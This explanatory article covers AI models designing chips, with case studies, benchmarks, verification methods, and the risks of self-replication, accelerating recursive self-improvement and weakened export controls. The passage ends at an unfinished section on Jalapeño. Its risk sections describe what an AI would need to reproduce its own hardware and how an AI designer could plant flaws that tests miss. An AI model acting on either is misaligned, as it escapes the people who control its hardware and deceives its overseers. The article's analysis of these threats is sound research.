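# AI models that design or reverse-engineer the hardware they run on: the risks and the debate over restrictions

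## What does it mean for a model to build the hardware it runs on?

AI models run on specialised chips, and in the 2020s engineers began using AI models to help design those chips. The help ranges from shortening a single arithmetic circuit to writing the logic of a small processor that can run a language model. Chip companies want it because designing an advanced chip is slow and expensive. People who study AI risk worry about it for three reasons. An AI system might help to reproduce the hardware it depends on. Better chips might speed up the development of better AI, which would then help design better chips. And design help might reach buyers whom governments are trying to stop from getting advanced chips. How serious each worry is depends largely on how chips are made and which parts of that work a model can do.

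### What a model needs in order to run

A language model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers learned in training. A fairly short program specifies how to combine them with the user's text. To produce one token (a word or piece of a word), a computer turns the text into numbers, multiplies those by the weights and adds up the products, layer after layer. In a simple design, each weight is used in roughly one multiplication per token, so a model with 800 million weights needs about 800 million multiplications per token. Running a trained model this way is called inference.

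An ordinary processor can do this arithmetic, but slowly. Accelerators, such as GPUs and Google's TPUs, are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, and they do thousands of the multiplications at once. They need memory that can deliver the weights fast enough. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate that the reference designs in *AIChipBench*, their test of how well AI agents design accelerators, spend 28% of their clock cycles waiting for memory. Large models do not fit on one chip, so a network has to connect many chips.

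A copy of a model's weights can't run without hardware and supporting software. When OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, its first inference chip, it also described kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an accelerator), memory systems, networking and scheduling. Broadcom contributes the silicon implementation and networking, and Celestica provides the boards and racks.

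### From specification to working chip

A small circuit called a multiply-and-add unit is enough to show how a chip is made. It multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. If the total is 10 and the inputs are 3 and 5, the new total is 25. Accelerators contain thousands of these units. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a much smaller chip with three of them, which a group of Claude agents designed under one person's direction.

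Work starts with a plain-language specification, such as "multiply two signed 8-bit numbers, add the product to a 32-bit total, and reset the total to zero on command." Architects then decide how many units the chip will have, where the memory sits and how numbers travel between them. They also choose an instruction set, the list of basic commands the processor can execute. For this specification, it might include one command to multiply and add, and another to clear the total. Hickey's chip uses RISC-V, an instruction set that is free for anyone to use.

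Engineers then write the logic as code. This is the register-transfer level, or RTL, usually in the language Verilog. The heart of the unit takes three lines:

```
always @(posedge clk)
  if (clear)       total <= 0;
  else if (enable) total <= total + a * b;
```

At each clock tick, the circuit clears the total, updates it or leaves it unchanged. A whole accelerator takes much more code, and the reference designs of Wang and colleagues range from 6,843 to 31,884 lines. RTL suits language models better than most other design stages do, because RTL is text and software can test it within minutes or hours.

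Verification checks that the design does what its specification says. In simulation, engineers feed in 3 and 5 and check that the result is 25. Even this unit has 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) combinations of inputs and total. A simulator testing a million per second would need about nine years to cover them all. Engineers therefore also use formal verification, a mathematical method that lets them review all the potential states of a group of circuits (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

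The errors that go undetected tend to involve timing and stored data. For example, if the neighbouring circuit is busy for one tick and our unit adds the same product again, the total becomes 40. Wang and colleagues built a small language-model circuit with a comparable defect. Its stored data first went wrong at the second transfer, but the chosen token was not wrong until the sixth, so a short test of the output would have missed the defect. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) treats the gap between a finite set of tests and what the designers intended as the main limitation in evaluating hardware that models have written.

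Next, EDA software, which engineers use to design and check chips, turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections. Our three lines become a few hundred gates. The three units take up 1,149 cells in Hickey's finished layout, where each cell is a ready-drawn gate or one-bit memory. The RTL also contained a fourth unit, deliberately switched off, which the software removed because it could never affect the output. Hickey's agents checked the netlist with a solver that searches for any input that makes the netlist and the Verilog produce different outputs.

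Physical layout gives every cell a position and draws the wires between them. It produces a GDSII file of the exact shapes the factory will print. Hickey's layout measures about 1 by 0.2 millimetres and holds 43,884 cells, of which only 11,212 do logic. The rest fill gaps and keep the electrical supply steady. The software added nearly a quarter of the logic cells to fix signal timing, which a reader couldn't infer from the three lines of Verilog.

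Layout also ties a design to a particular manufacturing process. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu used an AI agent to lay out the same small processor for two processes. Its speed, as calculated in software, was 100 megahertz in SkyWater's 130-nanometre process and 1.5 gigahertz in ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory offers.

Engineers can run a design on real hardware without making their own chip layout by loading it onto an FPGA, a chip they can rewire after manufacture. Running the multiply-and-add unit this way tests its logic well, but it is a much weaker test of the speed and power use of a custom chip, which needs its own cell libraries and physical checks.

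Tape-out is when the finished design goes to the factory. Hickey's design went to a community shuttle, a production run shared by many small designs. The shuttle closed on September 7, 2026, with delivery estimated for May 2027. No physical chip exists until then. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the pattern onto a silicon wafer layer by layer. Packaging cuts the wafer into chips and mounts them with their connections. In large accelerators, the chips usually sit right beside the memory. During bring-up, the next step, engineers power the chip, look for faults and write the kernels that feed each unit the right weights in the right order. The custom chip can't take in 3 and 5 and return 25 until this work is done.

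### Four activities that are easy to confuse

"AI designs its own chip" can refer to any of four activities, and they differ widely in difficulty.

A model can improve one part of a chip that people design, for instance by finding a version of the multiply-and-add unit with fewer gates. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* cites the example of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, which simplified the Verilog of an arithmetic circuit for a TPU.

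Designing a whole chip means covering the stages from specification towards layout. AI systems have done this for small processors, and James reported for the news site Tom's Hardware that an agent from the company Verkor took one all the way to a layout file. James adds that no AI-designed chip has reached physical silicon, which is too sweeping if co-design counts. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) records that an earlier project, Chip-Chat, co-designed a microcontroller with a language model and took it through tape-out on a shared manufacturing run.

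The word "designed" can also leave unclear how far a project got. The agents behind ACE-2, an accelerator in *Argus* (2026), ran a small language model on it in simulation for two tokens, which took 1.24 billion simulated clock cycles. *Argus* lists layout, tape-out, and even an FPGA prototype as missing.

Reverse engineering runs the stages backwards. It starts with a finished chip and uses measurements of its behaviour or photographs of its layers to work out what its circuits do, for example that a patch of several hundred gates multiplies and adds. Models have done parts of this work, but there is no public case so far of one recovering the complete design of a modern accelerator.

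Hardware replication means building new hardware able to run the model that helped design it. No AI system has done this on its own.

Two projects come close to a model building its own hardware. OpenAI's models sped up parts of Jalapeño's design, and by June 2026 samples of the chip were running one of the company's models, GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, in the lab. That might already count on a very literal reading, though OpenAI does not name the models that helped, and people at several companies designed and manufactured the chip. The second project is Redwood, an accelerator from the startup Architect Labs. According to *Redwood* (2026), an AI system generated the design from a specification by two human architects. Qwen, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), then helped design the next version while running on Redwood. That looks more like a loop, but Redwood exists only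 as a design loaded onto an FPGA from AMD, so the loop produced a new configuration for an existing chip. Redwood's figures for a custom chip are projections, as Buntz (2026) points out in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*.

### Von Neumann and Good

The ideas of machines that copy themselves and machines that improve on themselves are both older than the microprocessor. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a computing machine could reproduce. He proposed a tape that describes a machine and a constructor that reads the tape and builds the machine. Given a tape describing itself, the constructor builds a second constructor and then copies the tape into it. Von Neumann worked this out on a grid of abstract cells and never meant it for real hardware. Rossier, Stauffer and Tempesti, in *Efficient self-replication of digital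 circuits in programmable logic devices*, cite an estimate of some 800,000 cells for the machine and 12 million for the tape. They add that every later self-replicating circuit they know of copied a configuration within a programmable chip, and Redwood is at roughly the same stage. A chip's layout file corresponds to von Neumann's tape, and models can now write such files, but the constructor is still a foundry with its suppliers and staff. The statistician I. J. Good made an argument about self-improvement in 1965, which Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. It requires each machine to improve on the last, but not to copy itself. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work "could design even better machines", and he concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

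### Why the same help is dual-use

Something is dual-use if it has both ordinary and harmful uses. Chip-design assistance, meaning help from an AI model with any step between a chip's specification and its tape-out, is an unusually clear example. Phones, radios and hearing aids contain multiply-and-add units, as accelerators do, and a request to make one faster looks the same whoever sends it. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* describes an accelerator that does the arithmetic for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Hickey and Hsu both used ordinary consumer subscriptions.

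Any harm would depend on who gets the chip, how many they can make and what they run on it, and the chip's Verilog code contains very little of that information. Some developers still try to restrict this kind of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes automatic filters that target "ML accelerator design", among other things, and should leave most AI research unaffected.

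### Three worries that rest on different facts

The worry about reproduction is that an AI system could help make more of the hardware it runs on, and so depend less on the people who control that hardware now. Design skill is a small part of what this would take. Someone has to pay a foundry, obtain memory, and assemble and power the machines, and the people involved must either not notice what they are helping with or not mind. In Hickey's project, the agents prepared the irreversible steps, such as submissions and purchases, and a human carried them out. Building chips would also have to be a better option than running copies on existing accelerators. A mediocre chip would be enough, though, because it would only have to run the model at a usable speed, not train one. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that Jalapeño is not designed for training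 new models, which would hardly matter for this purpose.

AI progress can accelerate without a runaway system, with people in charge of every stage. OpenAI presents a loop of this kind, in which better infrastructure leads to better models, as a commercial advantage. For the loop to accelerate progress, chips designed with AI must be better than the ones engineers would have made anyway, or arrive sooner, and a shortage of computing power must be what limits AI research. The length of each cycle also matters, and Ord considers it pivotal. Jalapeño took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, which is only part of a cycle.

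Such a loop, in which AI helps build better AI that then does the same, is usually called recursive self-improvement. Writers disagree about how much the term covers. Ord includes cases where humans still do almost all the work, and by that definition recursive self-improvement has begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet".

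The worry about spread concerns people, and even a perfectly obedient model could contribute to that spread. The United States and its allies use export controls to limit China's access to advanced chips and the means of making them. Reinsch and Junusova's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* lists EDA software, design services and ready-made design blocks among the critical tools for developing semiconductors. A model's help would weaken the controls if a restricted company lacked design skill or software, the model could make up for that lack, and a foundry would manufacture the result. Better designs would help the company much less if it lacked a factory to make them. The chip would need to be better only than what the company could otherwise buy or design itself, not the best in the world.

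## Can a model design a working processor for language models by itself?

All three worries depend on how much of the design work a model can do without an engineer. From early 2023 the developer cpldcpu, in *LLM_HDL_Design*, tracked how well language models could write a small processor in Verilog. The developer stopped after June 2024 because Claude Sonnet 3.5 could write everything at the first attempt, so simple processors were no longer a useful test. In January 2026 the same developer tried a harder test, a processor that could run a language model.

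### SMOL-32

Starting from an empty folder, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote SMOL-32, a processor in Verilog designed to run the language model SmolLM2. SmolLM2 has 135 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and it ran on the processor in simulation. The developer's prompts were mostly the word "continue".

Claude worked through several earlier versions before reaching the Verilog, so it could check each version against the one before. It began with PyTorch, a software library that researchers commonly use to run language models, whose output could serve as the reference. A version in the programming language C spelled out the loops and multiplications that PyTorch handles internally. Assembly code then broke the C program down into the processor's own basic commands, which ran on an emulator, an ordinary program that imitates the planned processor. If the emulator produces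 the right token and the Verilog produces the wrong one, the fault is almost certainly in the Verilog, and comparing the two command by command will show where they diverge.

About 96% of the arithmetic was one operation, the multiply-and-add described earlier, so Claude gave the processor a dedicated instruction for it. A processor with only general-purpose instructions needs separate steps to fetch two numbers, multiply them, add the product and move to the next pair, and for SmolLM2 it would repeat these steps more than a hundred million times per token. Even if the dedicated instruction took no time, the other 4% of the arithmetic would limit the speedup to 25 times, assuming all the operations originally took equally long.

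Two of the bugs along the way differed in how easy they were to notice. One involved the return address, the place in the program where a processor resumes after finishing a subroutine. A processor that loses this address jumps to the wrong place, and the program usually goes visibly wrong soon afterwards. The other involved the exponential function, which a language model uses to turn raw scores into proportions that add up to one. Digital circuits can only approximate this function, and a processor with a poor approximation may keep running with slightly wrong numbers. People notice the error only if they compare those numbers with results from a version they trust.

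The finished design took 910 million clock cycles to produce one token.

### Is it a step "toward AI self-replication"?

The project presents itself as a step "toward AI self-replication". The obvious difficulty is that Claude designed the processor and SmolLM2 ran on it. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but we can work out what the same design would do with a large one. At 1 gigahertz, a billion cycles per second, SmolLM2 would take about 0.9 seconds per token. For a model with a trillion weights that uses all of them for every token (a "dense" model), the sum goes as follows:

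```
910 million cycles / 135 million weights  =  about 6.7 cycles per weight
1 trillion weights x 6.7 cycles           =  about 6.7 trillion cycles
6.7 trillion cycles / 1 billion a second  =  about 6,700 seconds
```

That is nearly two hours for one token, and an answer of a thousand tokens would take about 78 days. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and with 3% in use, a token would take a little over three minutes. But 1 gigahertz is a generous assumption for a design that has no layout. The small processor that Hsu's agent laid out for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process ran at a tenth of that speed.

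SMOL-32 is slow mostly because its design is very simple, and its speed is weak evidence of what AI systems can design in general. The reference accelerator that Wang and colleagues built for an 800-million-weight Qwen model needs 31.5 million cycles per token, which means it processes about 25 weights per cycle. SMOL-32 needs almost seven cycles for one weight, or roughly 170 times as many cycles per weight. An agent drafted components of the reference accelerator, and an engineer reviewed, edited and integrated them. Across the benchmark's tasks, agents' accepted designs typically ran at 0.77 to 1.02 times the speed of the reference.

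The word "continue" also makes the human's part look smaller than it was. The developer supplied a plan by choosing what Claude should build next, and Claude did the work within each stage. An AI system trying to reproduce its hardware would also have to choose the stages, including those that involve no programming.

The project describes its Verilog as "synthesizable", meaning that EDA software can turn it into gates, but this isn't true of the floating-point unit, the circuit that does arithmetic on numbers with fractions. Some Verilog features work only in a simulator, so code can run perfectly there without describing a circuit that can be built. Someone would have to replace the unit before loading SMOL-32 onto an FPGA or sending it to a factory. The figure of 910 million might also rise, because a real floating-point unit often needs several cycles per operation. Hsu's processor did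 reach a finished layout, but it handles only whole numbers and so doesn't need a floating-point unit.

SMOL-32 is good evidence that by early 2026 a publicly available model could translate one computation from a software library into a processor's logic with little technical help. It is weak evidence about self-replication, because the result was a simulation of an incomplete circuit running a much smaller model.

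### Redwood

Redwood, Architect Labs' FPGA accelerator, is a far more serious design. In August 2026 it was running Llama and Qwen models with several billion weights at 250 megahertz. The company's AI system wrote the RTL, a performance model (a program that predicts the chip's speed), test environments, formal proofs, firmware and kernels. According to the paper *Redwood*, this work took under two weeks, "with no human intervention below the specification". A change to the specification took less than 48 hours to re-check and load onto the hardware. The second figure may matter more, because designers rarely get a specification right at the first attempt, and a fast cycle lets them try several.

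According to Buntz, the two architects' specification was architectural, so it probably settled much of what determines an accelerator's speed, such as how many arithmetic units it has and how data reaches them. Without seeing the specification, it is hard to tell how much of the design came from the AI system. The system would have done most of the inventing if it was given only a page of targets, but with a detailed block diagram it would mainly have implemented the architects' design, though very quickly.

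Architect Labs used measurements from the FPGA to calibrate a model of how the same design would perform as a custom chip made in Samsung's 8-nanometre process. It compared the result with a real Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices that run AI locally. The projected chip has 1.75 times the Jetson's throughput and uses about 47% less power, which the company gives as 3.4 times the performance per watt. The choice of 8 nanometres was fair because Nvidia's chip is made with the same class of process.

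A software update had already raised the peak AI performance of Nvidia's Orin Nano from 40 to 67 trillion operations per second. In the same week as the Redwood announcement, Nvidia announced a successor for the first half of 2027 with twice the inference performance of the updated version. A manufactured Redwood would have to compete with that device. Redwood is also specialised for answering one request at a time with little delay and little power, and it is easier to beat a general-purpose product at that one job than at all the jobs it can do.

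The claim about Qwen's role in designing the next version is the most striking and the least documented. The paper's abstract calls it an early step toward recursive self-improvement, but doesn't name any component Qwen designed or estimate how much work it saved. The AI system that produced the first Redwood must have run on other hardware, because Redwood did not exist yet. To show that the loop contributes anything, Architect Labs would have to compare the next version with one designed without Qwen, or with the same Qwen running on an ordinary GPU. The second comparison would probably show no difference in quality, since a model gives much the same answers on any hardware that runs it correctly, so any gain from the loop would have to come from cheaper or faster answers.

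### Benchmark scores from 97% to 17%

SMOL-32, Redwood and the projects of the company Verkor are individual successes. Verkor's newer agent built an inference accelerator in 80 hours, according to the title of a paper cited in *CHIA* (2026). Such successes show that something is possible, but not how often the same approach fails. Benchmarks measure how often models fail, but their results seem hard to reconcile at first.

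Older tests leave little room for improvement. VerilogEval-v2, a set of 156 tasks from Nvidia, gives a model a specification and checks whether the Verilog it writes behaves correctly. In January 2025, ChipAgents (2025), a company that sells AI tools for chip design, reported solving 152 of them, or 97.4%. A year later, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argued in *ChipBench* that such tests were saturated and too narrow to reflect industrial work. Their replacement has 44 realistic modules built from smaller ones, and 89 debugging cases. It also asks AI models to write reference models, which are software versions of a circuit that engineers check the hardware against.

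In October 2026 Nvidia and ChipAgents released a much harder test, Build-A-Chip-Bench, in which an agent must go from a description of the chip's workload to a finished layout. The best agent used Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. Wallstreetcn's *英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测* reports that ChipAgents' chief executive says the test is difficult because it covers the whole design process. ChipAgents has a commercial interest in both the high score for its own product and the low score on a test it helped to write.

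However, a November test with no such connection supports the same conclusion. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on 24 digital and 9 analog tasks, each running from a specification to a physical layout. Separate software then checked each design's function, compliance with physical rules, and timing and power after layout. Over 396 runs, 25.0% of the final digital submissions and 35.2% of the analog ones qualified. Agents often failed to account for how a choice at one stage affects another. They also lost working versions while trying to improve them, and sometimes failed to repair faults they had diagnosed.

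The length of the process explains much of the gap between 97% and these scores. An agent that gets each of eight stages right 80% of the time and can't go back would finish only 17% of its designs (0.8⁸). Real agents can go back, but fixing a timing failure in the layout may require changing the RTL and then repeating the checks in between.

The same models also look much more capable when someone has done more of the design work beforehand. Wang and colleagues tested four agents on RTL alone, using decoders, the circuits that produce a model's tokens one after another. When the agents had a working accelerator to adapt, they succeeded in 48% to 79% of attempts, depending on the task. When they had to build full-size decoders from little more than interface definitions, they succeeded in 26% to 40%. On the four decoders that the agents attempted both ways, 408 of 704 attempts succeeded with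 the working accelerator and 239 of 704 without it.

Limited budgets also lower the scores. About a quarter of the attempts ended because the agent ran out of time, tool calls or tokens before submitting anything. One round of checking and synthesis on the 800-million-weight design takes 162 minutes, so an agent with twelve hours has time for only four. In a separate experiment on a small decoder that had to stay correct for 16 tokens, agents succeeded 40% of the time with the normal budget and 59% with 1.5 times that budget.

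The overall scores in this benchmark range from 16.5 to 25.0 out of 100. Each is an agent's success rate at building a correct decoder multiplied by its success rate at speeding one up, so the scores measure something different from the similar-looking results of the layout tests. To succeed at the second task, the agent must make a correct design at least 5% faster with at most 2% more area. Fable 5.1's score of 25.0 reflects a success rate of roughly one half on each task. More than a third of the attempts to speed up a design ended without a correct design.

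An average success rate can be a misleading measure of risk, because someone who wants an accelerator needs only one good design and can discard the failures. Agents built the decoder for the billion-weight Llama model from interfaces in 39.5% of attempts. If attempts were independent, three of them would produce at least one acceptable design 78% of the time. They are not fully independent, but luck plays a large part. When agents made three attempts at the same adaptation task, the outcomes differed in 26 of 64 cases. Including failed attempts, a successful full-size decoder built from interfaces took between 46 and 184 hours of agent time, which is little compared with the cost of an engineering team. However, the person must still be able to verify which designs are good.

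### Do agents understand what they are designing?

An agent can improve a chip by reasoning about it or by trying many settings and keeping the best. Reasoning should carry over to a new kind of chip, while a search has to start again and needs a fast simulator to test settings. In *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?*, Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo (2026) separated the two by giving the same agent the same problem in two forms.

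The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had to choose 15 settings of a GPU, such as the number of processor cores and the size of its caches (small, fast memories close to the arithmetic units). Each design had to fit within a fixed chip area, and a simulator estimated how long it would take to run nine matrix multiplications. In one version of the problem, the agent saw the names of the settings and measurements. In the other, which was otherwise identical, it saw the settings as 15 unnamed numbers between 0 and 1, and the measurements were also unnamed. Half of the runs added a critic, a second copy of the model that reviewed the search so far and suggested where to look next.

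| Form of the problem | Best design of all runs (microseconds) | Average of each run's best | Simulator calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named settings | 709.9 | 718.9 | 58 |
| Named settings, with critic | 713.8 | 744.2 | 128 |
| Anonymous settings, with critic | 719.3 | 781.0 | 151 |
| Anonymous settings | 750.1 | 819.9 | 194 |

Working alone, the agent that saw the settings' names found designs 12.3% faster on average and needed 70% fewer simulator calls. Its recorded reasoning resembles an engineer's. At one point it decided that cache was being wasted and cut it almost to the minimum to make room for more cores, then dropped the idea when the next results were worse. It also rejected the critic's advice to raise the memory speed because it had read the simulator's code and found that the speed was fixed. With anonymous settings, the agent only kept track of which numbers had scored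 well.

Sharan and colleagues are nevertheless cautious, because the critic recovered most of the gap for the agent with anonymous settings and did not help the other agent. They suggest that knowledge and criticism may be substitutes, since both are ways of deciding where to look next. The critic did close about three quarters of the gap in the best design from all the runs, but it closed less than two fifths in the average run. The averages seem the better guide to the value of knowing the names, since a single lucky run can determine the best result, though with five or six runs per condition neither figure is firm.

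The problem may also have been too easy, because many combinations of settings scored almost equally well and a blind search could find a good one. The best design beat a simulated Nvidia H200 by 5.4%, but the agent was tuning for nine multiplications, while Nvidia has to serve thousands of different workloads. Sharan and colleagues leave their title question open and plan harder versions of the problem with fewer simulator calls, which would penalise guessing. The evidence so far suggests that agents use knowledge of hardware when they have it, but can do nearly as well without it on easy problems.

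### How people can check a design they did not write

Engineers have always checked chips designed by others, and the same methods work on an AI system's design. The difference is that an agent can produce tens of thousands of lines of RTL in a day or two, far more than anyone will read closely, so people have to rely on tests, proofs and tools.

Coverage measures how much of a design the tests have exercised, for example the share of its lines that have run or of its planned situations that have occurred. *Redwood* reports that every block of the accelerator reached 95%, a respectable figure. But coverage records only that a line ran, not whether the result was right. Three tests that clear the total, add a product, and do nothing would run every line of the multiply-and-add unit shown earlier, but they would leave nearly all of its possible inputs untried and miss an accidental double addition.

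Checking each block separately also leaves the connections between blocks unchecked. Wang and colleagues tried to build a reference decoder for a Qwen model with 27 billion weights. Each operation and each layer passed its own tests, but the assembled decoder failed 18 of 1,400 cases. Two rounds of repairs still left one or two failures.

The same researchers measured how much a good test suite can miss. They took 69 agent-built designs that had passed every check, including hidden ones, and ran them on new sequences of text under new conditions. Within the 32 tokens for which the original tests had required correct behaviour, 45 of the designs failed at least once. Most of the designs were nearly right, since the output was exactly correct for 2,123 of the 2,208 sequences. Only 9 of the 85 failures occurred when the text was the only thing that was new. The rest occurred when the memory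 responded late, when the circuit restarted partway through its work, or when it began with data already stored. These events are common in real machines, but a tester who thinks of the chip as a program that turns text into text could easily overlook them.

Wang and colleagues planted 48 known faults to check how well their tests detect errors. Their full grading procedure caught 43 of the faults, while the public tests that the agents could see caught 3. A design that passes every public test may therefore still be far from correct, and 148 designs in the study passed all the public tests but failed the final grading.

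Better checks also make agents better designers. When the tests reported only that the output was wrong, agents produced an acceptable design in 144 of 384 attempts. That rose to 208 when the tests also reported that some stored data was wrong, and to 295 when they showed exactly where. Agent time per successful design fell by half. So improving verification to make AI-written chips safer to use will probably also make them easier to produce.

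Formal verification, which covers all possible inputs, used to take teams of experts years, but AI agents have greatly reduced that work. Hickey's project began with empty code repositories on July 6, 2026, and reached tape-out in five weeks, with formal verification at each layer from the application down to the chip. A small program called a proof kernel checks each step of a proof, so people don't have to trust the model that wrote it, but they do have to read the statement it proves. A proof that the multiply-and-add unit always computes the right total doesn't establish its speed or power use. If the statement assumes that the neighbouring circuit is never busy, the chip can still fail when that circuit is busy, even though the proof is valid.

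This becomes a bigger problem when one AI system writes everything. Architect Labs' system generated Redwood's design as well as its test environments and proofs. If it misread a line of the specification, it could have repeated the mistake in all of them, and the tests and proofs would not have caught it. Commercial EDA tools and runs on a real FPGA give some protection because they don't depend on the system's reading of the specification. SMOL-32 had a similar safeguard in PyTorch, which Claude did not write. But its chain of comparisons did not include a synthesis tool, which would have shown immediately that the floating-point unit could not be turned into gates. Neither kind of check can replace the other, because they find different mistakes.

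All these methods are best at finding accidental flaws. A person or an AI system that wanted to plant a flaw could make it depend on conditions that the tests don't cover, and high coverage would not rule this out. Planting such a flaw is harder when the designer never sees the tests. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the agents could get correct answers from the reference program but could not read its code, and they never received the results of the hidden tests. The grader also checked the protected files for changes. A buyer of an AI-written design could ask for the same arrangement, with someone other than the supplier writing and keeping the final tests.

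## How much do AI models contribute to the chips AI companies use?

A flaw in a data-centre accelerator can set a company back by months, whereas a failed benchmark attempt wastes only some computing time. Google and OpenAI have still used AI to help design such accelerators. Their models mostly did jobs such as arranging blocks or shrinking an arithmetic circuit, which are narrower than the work of the agents behind SMOL-32 and Redwood. Nearly all the figures come from the companies, and outsiders have tested only the claim about Google's AlphaChip in detail.

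### How AlphaChip places blocks

A large chip contains millions of small logic gates and some big ready-made blocks called macros, many of which are memory arrays. Someone has to decide where the macros go before software can wire the chip. If a thousand wires join two blocks, moving the blocks half a millimetre closer together removes half a metre of wire, which usually reduces power use and signal delay. But the move may take space from a third block or squeeze too many wires through one gap. There are too many possible arrangements to try them all.

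Google researchers trained a model to place macros on a chip in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the task to a board game. The model starts with an empty grid and places one macro at a time, then a conventional program arranges the small gates around them in clusters. The reward is a quick estimate of the layout's quality, based on the length of its wires, how densely the cells are packed and how congested the wiring is. Finishing every trial layout with commercial tools would take far too long.

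AlphaChip trains on blocks from earlier chips before it starts on a new one. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on the open-source Ariane processor, a model without this training needed 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one produced in six. AlphaChip is not a language model, and it only places blocks.

Google sent TPU v5e to the factory with 10 AlphaChip layouts in August 2020, TPU v5p with 15 in 2021 and the Trillium generation with 25 in 2022, according to Goldie and colleagues. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens up AlphaChip* reports that the wires in the v5e blocks were 3.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts. Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology* says AlphaChip handled a limited set of blocks and people still did most of the work.

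### Did AlphaChip beat the existing tools?

The researchers' 2021 article in *Nature* described floorplans "superior or comparable to those produced by humans", made in under six hours. In February 2023, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues posted a test in which human experts and a much older method, simulated annealing, did better than the researchers' method. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps the ones that improve it. To avoid getting stuck, it also keeps some that make the layout worse, but fewer as the search goes on.

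Goldie and colleagues replied that the critics had not run AlphaChip properly. They said the critics had skipped the practice stage, which was like testing a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. By their account, the critics had also used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience and half as many GPUs, stopped training too early, and chosen 45- and 12-nanometre chip designs, whereas Google works at 7 nanometres and below. The chip researcher Igor Markov also alleged scientific misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny. *Nature* published an addendum in 2024 that they say upheld the work.

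Cheng and colleagues then repeated the test and revised their paper as *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. This time they started from a version of AlphaChip that Google had already trained and released. They used about ten times as many experience-gathering processes as before, doubled the recommended amount of training and added 7-nanometre designs. The results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor laid out for a 45-nanometre process, show how far the methods can differ:

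| Method | Quick estimate of cost (lower is better) | Wire in the final layout | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, already trained by Google | 0.970 | 33.2 metres | 21,507 processor-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 metres | 896 processor-hours |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 metres | under 12 hours of work |
| Cadence's commercial placement tool | 1.024 | 23.1 metres | 2.6 processor-hours |

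On BlackParrot, the human layout has the worst estimated score but uses 22% less wire than AlphaChip's. A model trained to improve the estimate can therefore do so without producing a better layout. BlackParrot is one of the worse cases for AlphaChip, though. Across nine combinations of design and manufacturing process, annealing gave shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven, but AlphaChip did better in six on one measure of timing, the total amount by which signals arrive late. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases.

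The new test answers most of the objections about training and computing power, but it can't reproduce how Google uses AlphaChip on its confidential TPU blocks. Cheng and colleagues also complain that neither the data nor the code behind the original article is fully available. In a blind internal Google study in May 2020, which outsiders can't check, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4 with three ties, and another 15 to 1 with four ties. Goldie and colleagues explain that standard software licences forbid public comparisons with the vendors' products.

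Both sides could be right about their own tests. AlphaChip may have beaten the commercial tools of 2020 on Google's blocks and still lose to later tools on public designs. Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that they were fit to manufacture, since the TPU team would hardly risk a multi-billion-dollar project to support a research paper. It is weaker evidence that AlphaChip is better on average, because if engineers make two layouts of each block and keep the better one, AlphaChip helps them even if it loses most of the comparisons.

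### AlphaEvolve's circuit

Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit for a TPU by changing the chip's code, not its layout. Gemini models write variations of a program, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become the starting point for further variations. The paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the change as a Verilog rewrite that removed unnecessary bits from a circuit engineers had already heavily optimised. The new version had to pass verification before Google put it into an upcoming TPU.

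The multiply-and-add unit from earlier keeps a 32-bit total, but some of those bits can be unnecessary. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384, so if the unit always clears its total after at most a thousand products, the total stays below 16.4 million and fits in 25 bits. The other seven bits waste area and power. A person can miss this because the limit of a thousand may appear in a different part of the design.

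Google DeepMind gives no figure for the area or power that the rewrite saved. The saving in silicon could be smaller than in the Verilog, because EDA software removes some redundant logic automatically, as it did with the switched-off unit in Hickey's chip. By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the agent had become a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean described one of its circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon. That sounds like a bigger change than the earlier rewrite, but no measurement is given for it either.

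### What OpenAI's models did for Jalapeño

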